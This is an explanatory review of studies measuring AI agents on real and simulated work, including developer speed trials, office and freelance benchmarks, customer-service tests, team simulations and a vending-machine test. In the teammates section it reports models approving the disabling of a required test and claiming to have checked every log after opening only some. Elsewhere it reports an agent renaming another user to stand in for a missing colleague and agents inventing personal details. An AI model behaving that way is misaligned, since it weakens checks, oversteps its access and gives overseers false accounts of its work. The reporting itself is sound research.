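*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use any tool or none.

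The developers recorded how long each job took, including the time spent making changes that reviewers requested. This avoids much of the trouble with automatic graders, because a job was normally finished only when it met the project's own standards.

AI increased the time the developers took by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

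Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. In METR's time-horizon research, the same kind of knowledge gave established staff an advantage over contractors.

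Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge. They warned against applying the result to beginners, small new projects or later models. The trial is out of date as a measurement of what AI does for programmers today. It still shows that self-assessments can be unreliable, since developers who had just spent months using these tools were wrong even about whether they had sped up or slowed down.

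### Why the trial could not simply be repeated

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the original group. The developers completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

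METR regards both figures as unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Leaving jobs out of a trial can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour jobs on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long job out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

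METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people. One participant finished none of the jobs that had to be done without AI. Developers who left an agent running while they worked on something else found it hard to say how long a job had taken. METR concluded from its conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it couldn't tell from the data by how much.

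Surveys give much larger estimates. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before. For example, a researcher might produce an interactive chart in a tenth of the usual time without adding much to the project.

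The 2025 trial makes such estimates hard to take at face value. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### Newer evidence on speed

Studies can get around developers' refusal to work without AI by giving it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program, which gives a language model additional training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they were about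 1.8 times as fast.

That is a large gain from one model to another, and it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. But the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI. It is also less realistic than the earlier trials, in which developers did their own jobs in their own projects. In the pilot, everyone had the same self-contained task, and success could be measured with a clock. The gain might be smaller, or possibly larger, in a project with a million lines of code and demanding reviewers.

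Company records cover more ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million events, such as code changes, task updates and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the study could compare changes in work at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since firms chose when to adopt, but it covers far more people, working as they normally would.

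Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output of software did not rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was review. Each change took longer to check, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The extra checking by colleagues therefore offset part of the time that agents saved the programmers.

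## How do agents do on whole jobs taken from offices and freelancers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from programming. In autumn 2025, two research teams tested agents on a much wider range of paid work and got very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared agents' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gave agents complete freelance projects, and the best agent finished only 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

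### Office tasks in 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Of the 43 benchmarks compared in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, GDPval covers the broadest range of occupations and activities.

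Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work by a professional. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, which Brand and Burnham (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI, compares three such tests. In one task it describes, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the international standards that the quote must meet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

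OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public and had experts from the relevant occupations grade the results. Each grader read the request and the files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. Graders could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models used a lot of long dashes and Grok's work occasionally included its name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so personal taste probably affected the rankings.

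Claude Opus 4.1 did best in this first round, with the 47.6% mentioned above. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, but much of its losing work was still usable. When other experts looked again at the cases it had lost, they rated its work as bad or catastrophic in about 29% of them and preferred it to the professional's in another 23%. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use.

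Even good work takes time to check. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time needed when a professional lets a model try once and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time the professional spends reviewing its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional needs to do the whole job. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That saves 11% of the professional's time, although GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professional.

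With these review times, a model has to succeed on more than about 28% of tasks to save any time. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, would have slowed the professional down. The formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, but it also assumes that the professional always starts again from scratch, when repairing the model's draft might be quicker.

### What happened when OpenAI shortened the instructions

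GDPval's prompts include context that workers would often have to find for themselves. To see how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed directions to particular data in the files, advice on how to approach the job and detailed formatting requirements. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

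This is more direct evidence than METR's messiness scores, which come from comparing different tasks, because here only the instructions changed. But it is one experiment on one 2025 model, and it doesn't show whether a person would have done better with the shorter instructions.

GDPval leaves out other kinds of messiness. The agent gets one request and submits one set of results, with no chance to ask a question or respond to comments. OpenAI also excluded work that depends on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

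### Complete projects for a client

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They built it mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 per project. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered.

The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours. One of the longest was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, starting from photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

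Three evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it succeeded. To succeed, the agent's work must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did and be something a reasonable client would accept. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, partly because many of the failures were obvious. For example, agents submitted eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. About 46% of the deliverables were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files.

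The best agent in the first round, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The work it completed was worth $1,720, out of $143,991 for the full set. Agents did best at editing audio, generating images, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

GPT-5 took both tests, so the choice of model can't explain the contrast. The table compares the tests on the features that might.

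| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Freelancers supplied projects they had completed |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, videos, 3D models and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Information in the brief | Everything necessary | Everything necessary |
| Standard for success | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
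| GPT-5's first score | 39% | 1.7% |

Shorter instructions hurt GPT-5's performance on GDPval, but the freelance projects came with complete instructions, so vague instructions don't explain the agents' results on those projects. Brand and Burnham describe both tests as cleaner than ordinary office work, because the agent gets everything it needs and nothing irrelevant.

The standards for success are also fairly close, because both require the agent to match a professional. Grading GPT-5's GDPval work on acceptability alone would have raised its score, since much of the work that lost was acceptable, even though client acceptance sounds like the stricter standard. The freelance evaluators don't seem to have been unreasonably harsh either. Two of the study's authors rechecked a sample of 50 projects and found none that had been wrongly failed. A proper comparison would have the same people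 grade the same work under both rules.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, found that agents were no less successful on longer freelance projects than on shorter ones. This is evidence against length as the explanation, even though the freelance projects took about four times as long as the GDPval tasks and GDPval win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Agents still could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The time-horizon curve therefore fits these projects badly.

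Limits on the agents' time and software probably explain a little of the contrast. In the first round, most agents had an hour per project and lacked much of the software a designer would use. Brand and Burnham report that the benchmark's builders later allowed much more time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

The number of files could matter too. GDPval's public tasks average about two reference files, and the freelance projects involve more files and more file types. About 15% of the agents' freelance deliverables had inconsistencies, such as files that did not match each other, but far more were poor or incomplete.

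The kind of output best explains the results. Evaluators had to be able to judge each freelance project by viewing or listening to it in a web browser, which favoured visual and audio work. Agents in 2025 were much better with text than with video or 3D models. They were also bad at checking such work, so an agent could submit a broken animation without noticing.

The choice of projects also widened the contrast. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so the benchmark omits some of the freelance work that agents do best. This explanation fits the pattern of successes and failures, but it is still an inference. To test it, the same evaluators would need to grade a set of freelance writing and research projects to the same standard.

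### Does the contrast still hold?

The gap between the best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index was as large as ever in February 2026. Brand and Burnham reported a best score of 74% on GDPval, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%.

The freelance scores then rose quickly. In July, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to figures from its developer, Anthropic, cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

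Agents no longer fail nearly all of these freelance projects, but the best model still fails most of them. It now does about as well on them as the leading models did on GDPval a year earlier, which is well below the 74% that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached on GDPval by February.

Some of the July improvement came from better harnesses. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found that this review helped, but because the Center changed the models and harnesses together, its results don't show how much each contributed. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, three times the limit for the other two models, because it costs more to run.

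As agents' work gets better, it becomes harder to judge. One project included a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client would discover this only by opening the model.

The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators' results on older models. On newer models, it passed far too much work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed, although it still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

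Results from real office work also depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. These jobs require the agent to gather context and use several tools. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, meeting about two-thirds of the grading criteria on average.

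*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up, tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent can therefore meet most of the requirements of a job and still not do it well enough to be left in charge of it. The evidence comes from only one small organisation, but the models are current and the tasks are real.

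### Finding the right file among 166

Agents on GDPval and the freelance projects start with the files they need, but in most offices those files sit among old drafts and other people's projects. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate this clutter in *APEX-Agents* for investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They work for Mercor, the evaluation company that also took part in the study of organisational difficulty.

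Teams of professionals took roles such as partner and analyst and spent 5 to 10 days on each of 33 invented projects. They sent emails, did research and produced reports, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that require an agent to use these files along with applications such as mail, chat and spreadsheets.

One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, its share price divided by its earnings per share. The division is trivial, but the agent has to take the share price from a particular valuation model and the earnings from financial statements with a particular date. Professionals who had not written the tasks averaged about 1.4 hours per task on the 96 they tried.

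An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have about four criteria on average. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of the criteria but passed only 24.0% of the time. Over eight attempts at each task, it passed at least once on 36.7% of the tasks but every time on only 13.4%, so its results were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the tasks.

A language model grades the answers. Unlike the automatic judge for the freelance projects, it worked well, agreeing with human graders on 98.5% of 747 decisions. Grading is easier here because most tasks require only a written answer and the criteria concern specific facts. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which could have favoured its own answers, but a small check found no sign of this.

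The low scores don't prove that cluttered folders are the problem. While writing the tasks, the experts tested them on leading models and made them harder in response, so the test may exaggerate how often agents would fail at ordinary work. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the harness lowered the models' scores by giving them dozens of unfamiliar tools. Running the same tasks with only the necessary files would show how much the clutter matters.

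Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best score to 30% by February. Later results need to be compared with care because harnesses and settings differ. For example, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested models at their default level of reasoning, while the public leaderboard uses the maximum.

### From the wrong search to missing common sense

A pass rate doesn't show what went wrong. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' mistakes on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The company Surge AI built the shop, and the agents use tools to search its databases of customers, products, orders and support requests. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks.

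Ritchie and colleagues sorted the failures into five levels. Weaker models mostly failed at the first two, and stronger models mostly at the last two.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Use a tool with the right settings | Nova 1 Pro needed customers with gold status but searched for a customer whose ID was "gold" |
| 2. Planning | Do the steps in a sensible order | Mistral Medium searched for orders of a recalled part without first looking up its product number |
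| 3. Adaptability | Try something else when a step fails | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not carry the cards |
| 4. Groundedness | Keep to the facts it has | Kimi K2 Turbo had instructions giving the year as 2025 but searched for orders from 2024 and reported them as orders from 2025 |
| 5. Common sense | Understand what nobody has spelled out | GPT-5 did not recognise a request for a refund on a delivered package as a return |

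Strong models still made lower-level mistakes, but they often recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for a customer using an email address it had invented, got no result, and then found the customer another way. In the Vortex Labs case, it treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name.

The order of the levels fits how scores improved. Amazon's Nova rose from 4% to 27% in one generation and Google's Gemini Pro from 19% to 40%, while GPT-5.2 scored only four points higher than GPT-5. One would expect this pattern if basic mistakes are easier to fix than failures of common sense. But Ritchie and colleagues did not count the failures at each level, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The ranking is therefore useful for describing how those agents failed, but it is weaker evidence about what limits current agents.

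In one failure of common sense, GPT-5 misread a message from a customer who wanted a better graphics card. She wrote that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim". She was identifying herself so that the shop could find her account, but GPT-5 took this as an instruction and tried to change the name.

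## How do agents cope when the work depends on other people?

An office worker can ask a customer to clarify a request, but in most of the tests described so far, an agent has nobody to ask and doesn't need anyone's permission or agreement. Barres et al. found that prominent benchmarks include almost no work with colleagues. Researchers commonly add other people to a test with simulated users, which are language models that play customers, colleagues or suppliers.

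### A software firm with simulated colleagues

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own chat system, shared files, code repository and project-planning site. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours creating 175 tasks in areas such as programming, human resources and finance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all the colleagues, each with a profile that gives a name, role and responsibilities. A human worker should be able to do every task without going back to the person who set it, but may have to ask colleagues. In one finance task, for example, the agent has to ask the right finance director to clarify ambiguous points.

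Each task has several checkpoints, such as finding a file or messaging the right person, and each checkpoint is worth a number of points. The score for a task is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

Under this formula, an agent that earns three out of four points scores 37.5%, and one that earns all four scores 100%. Agents get some credit for progress but much more for finishing the job.

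Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did best, completing 30.3% of the tasks and scoring 39.3% with partial credit. These figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses. The older GPT-4o completed 8.6%. Agents have improved so much since then that these results are mainly of historical interest.

The agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier, such as collecting information from several colleagues and entering it in a spreadsheet. They did badly on tasks that used the chat system, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of poor communication skills. But they also struggled with the online office software, where some agents got stuck because they failed to close a welcome message. The low scores on office work therefore partly reflect trouble with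 websites. Xu and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so we can't tell how far the agents were from human performance.

Some of the failures were social. One agent had to introduce itself to the team and asked a colleague, Alex, whom to meet next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi from the frontend team, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed on the chat system, so it renamed a different user to that person's name.

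*Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) describes a similar lapse in a much longer test. An agent played a financial adviser with five projects to finish in 20 simulated working days, and earned 71.5% of the points. It planned well, did most of the core analysis well and wrote regularly to its simulated colleagues. But on day 17 a colleague pointed out errors in a stress test, and the agent never corrected them. In the final week it sent ten blank messages, possibly because it had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A single run shows that the problem can still occur, but not how often.

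### Serving a customer correctly every time

A customer-service agent has to satisfy the customer and obey its employer's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests both, with 165 tasks set in an online shop or an airline. A simulated customer has instructions about what to ask for, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. Some requests break the policy, and the agent has to refuse them. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

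Later versions of τ-bench make the customer less passive. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds telephone support tasks where the customer can also use tools, as when a technician talks somebody through a repair. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personalities.

A company that uses an agent to handle thousands of returns needs it to get the same kind of request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is about 17%.

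In practice, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. If an agent succeeds on six of eight attempts at a task, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain only successes, so its pass^4 on that task is about 21%.

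Real results usually fall more slowly than the 80% example suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate and its pass^4 are both 80%. That agent is much easier to use, because its employer can learn which requests to send to a person.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25% on the retail tasks. *BizAgentBench* (October 2026) tests agents on long business tasks in which they must reach a goal while following rules about how to do so. GPT-6 Sol succeeded 61.3% of the time, but its rate for three successes in a row was 40.0%. If it were equally likely to fail on every task, that rate would be about 23%, and if it always failed on the same tasks, the rate would be 61.3%. The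 actual rate is between the two, so GPT-6 Sol is reliable on some of these tasks but still erratic on others.

### Teammates who cause trouble

When an agent fails in TheAgentCompany, it may have handled a colleague badly or been unable to do the job. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates these explanations. They gave 19 models 240 tasks, drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations.

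Each model does each task in three versions. It first works alone with all the facts, and if it fails, the task doesn't count towards its score. It then does the task in a small team where everyone behaves well. In the third version, a teammate causes a problem, for example by withholding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. This teammate's lines are fixed, and language models choose the next one by classifying the agent's last message. Other models play the remaining teammates. A program checks the final result.

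Scores were 20.2 to 46.6 points lower with the troublesome team than with the well-behaved one. Gemini 4 Argon had the smallest drop and DeepSeek V4 Pro the largest. Because the models had already solved these tasks alone, a lack of technical ability can't explain much of the drop.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of trouble. The table gives average scores in the third version for the five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

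| What the agent has to do | What goes wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Handle conflict | A teammate demands a worse split of resources and threatens to leave | 16% |
| Show emotional intelligence | A teammate who holds a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45% |
| Take the initiative | Something important is nobody's job | 73% |
| Take over a task | A weaker model has cheated or written a false record | 81% |
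| Keep the team on track | A senior teammate fixes on a minor problem near a deadline | 83% |
| Share and seek information | A teammate doesn't realise that a fact matters | 88% |
| Resist unsafe pressure | A teammate keeps pushing for a dangerous shortcut | 96% |
| Report misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100% |

Agents handled conflict better than their low score suggests. In one task, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood, and the agent is told to find the split worth the most to both groups together. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to walk away. The leading models gave in like this in 81% of runs, but their agreements still kept 95% of the best possible value on average. Many managers would give up two points to keep a partner, and the scoring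 rule is designed to reward firmness. The result is more worrying for a business whose agent negotiates with suppliers that have learned to use threats.

Agents failed to take initiative for a different reason. They usually acted when they noticed a need, but they often didn't notice it. In one task, an agent on a university purchasing team sees a notice that a supplier will raise prices by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an approved order for £18,640 waiting until Monday. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but placed only its own orders. In a smaller comparison, three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated day and 72% on a busy one.

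Some models with good safety records behaved less safely in larger groups. Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more teammates were in favour. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved it. In another task, the agent had to review the test logs of sixteen teammates, one of whom had deleted evidence of misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 often opened only some of the logs but made a claim about all of them. They missed the deletion this way in 74% of runs, whereas the two OpenAI models opened every log.

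Agents seem to have much less trouble with ordinary cooperation. Excluding tasks taken over from another model, the leading models scored only 3.2 points lower in a well-behaved team than when working alone. The large drops therefore show how agents deal with difficult teammates, and the effect on a typical office job depends on how often such trouble arises there. The teammates were scripts and models, and Wu and colleagues note that agents may behave differently with people.

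### Bargaining for real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, who each had a budget of $100. In December 2025, a Claude model interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then advertised goods, made offers and agreed deals in the company's chat system, and could not consult the employees once trading began.

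Anthropic ran four markets with the same employees and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market counted, an all-Opus one, but the employees didn't know which until they had filled in a survey about all four.

In the market where the deals were real, the agents made 186 of them, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Some results were odd. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and the agents invented personal details while arranging a day out with an employee's dog.

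In the mixed markets, employees with the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Anthropic compared items that sold in more than one market and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices.

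The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to find out whether an agent bargains well, even outside the experiment. But the experiment was a friendly market of volunteers from one company, and the agents only had to reach agreement with other Claude models. It shows that agents can complete ordinary trades with real consequences, but it doesn't show that they could bargain well against a person trying to exploit them.

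### Do simulated users behave like people?

Project Deal's goods were real, but most other results in this section depend on models or scripts playing people. If these simulated people behave unrealistically, the scores may be wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this by having people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent.

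Seshadri and colleagues chose six groups of three tasks, grouped by how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. With American participants as customers, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. They conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy.

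Some of that pattern would appear even if simulated and real customers behaved identically. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. So some tasks probably ended up in the hardest group through bad luck and would look easier in any second test.

The averages mostly avoid this problem. The researchers' choice of tasks set the agent's average with simulated customers at 50%. Its average was 50.6% with white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The simulation roughly matched the agent's performance with the first group but overestimated it with the second, a difference that a single overall score would hide. Averages for young participants in the other three countries fell in between, at 43.5% to 46.2%.

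An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, all 165 tasks and 31 user simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

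Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode". People often write short messages and leave out details, so the agent has to ask for them. A simulator might give a name, email address, order number and date all at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Polite language appeared in 49% of its messages and 15% of people's. Simulators also complained less when things went wrong.

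The people who had played the customers often disagreed with the program that scores τ-bench. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had passed. These disagreements show that a τ-bench score is a poor measure of whether customers would be happy. They don't prove that the program was wrong, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

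The human participants were not quite real customers either, because they were following instructions about what to want. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of the human participants had misunderstood their instructions or only partly followed them. Real customers are less likely to forget what they want, so agents may do somewhat better with them than both studies suggest.

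More realistic simulators would help, but they are hard to make. Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits improved, but it resembled people less overall. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling their simulator to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented badly. Newer and more capable models are not reliably better at playing customers. Wu and colleagues scripted the difficult teammate, which keeps it from being too obliging but makes it far less varied than a real colleague.

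Zhou and colleagues still defend simulators for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. They recommend that researchers also test agents with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. Success with a simulator is weak evidence that an agent can serve the public. Failure is harder to dismiss, because an agent that ignores a clear and polite suggestion from a simulated colleague is unlikely to do better with a real colleague who is vague or impatient.

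## What does running a simulated vending machine test?

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how agents cope when mistakes carry over, as they do in a business, by putting them in charge of a simulated vending machine for months at a time. An agent that forgets to order drinks on Monday may have nothing to sell on Friday and less money for stock the week after. In tests with simulated customers, an agent that mishandles one customer usually fails only that task.

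Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who founded the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, wanted to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly towards a goal over a very long job. METR had found that models gain much less than people do from extra time, but its tasks involved difficult AI research. The steps in running a vending machine, such as ordering crisps and setting prices, are easy. If an agent can do each step but the business still fails, the length of the job is a more likely cause than its difficulty.

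A run uses more than 20 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. According to a slide shown at the conference AI Engineer (2026), the later version of the test takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 10 for τ-bench and 175 for APEX-Agents. Backlund and Petersson chose this subject partly for safety reasons. In many scenarios where AI becomes dangerous, it first has to acquire money, so they wanted to know how well models can do that.

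### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine, which has six slots for small items and six for large ones. It uses a search engine to find popular products and wholesalers near its address, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. The wholesalers are real companies, but the model GPT-4o writes their replies, using facts about each company from the web.

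The agent orders goods by sending an email that lists the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storeroom a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive. It can operate the machine only by instructing a second agent, which stands in for a human or robot helper and can fill the slots, set prices and collect the cash.

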